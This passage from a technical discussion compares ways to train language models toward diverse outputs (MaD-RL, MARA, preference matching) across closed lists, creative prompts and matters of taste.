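For a closed list like the colors of the rainbow, a developer can write down the valid answers, so there is little reason to use a reward model to determine them. MaD-RL can then train toward an equal share for each answer, and MARA can use a correctness check as its threshold. Writing the list is easy for rainbow colors or months, but nobody could do it for every prompt that users send. A policy trained on some lists might also learn to spread its answers on others. The ocean-style prompts give modest support for this, since the policy carried its training over to new prompts but made more mistakes when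 it had to work out the list itself.

Prompts for jokes and stories have no list of correct answers, so developers need a way to measure how different the answers are and a way to judge their quality. A trained classifier is the best-supported measure of difference so far, though it can count answers as different when a user would consider them the same. Judging quality is harder because reward models have a mixed record on creative writing.

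For drinks and other questions of taste, the developer needs to know how many people want each answer. Most of the methods in the table would push coffee and tea toward equal shares even if 90% of users wanted coffee. Preference matching can follow people's tastes if the reward model has learned them accurately, and MaD-RL can do the same if someone has run a survey.
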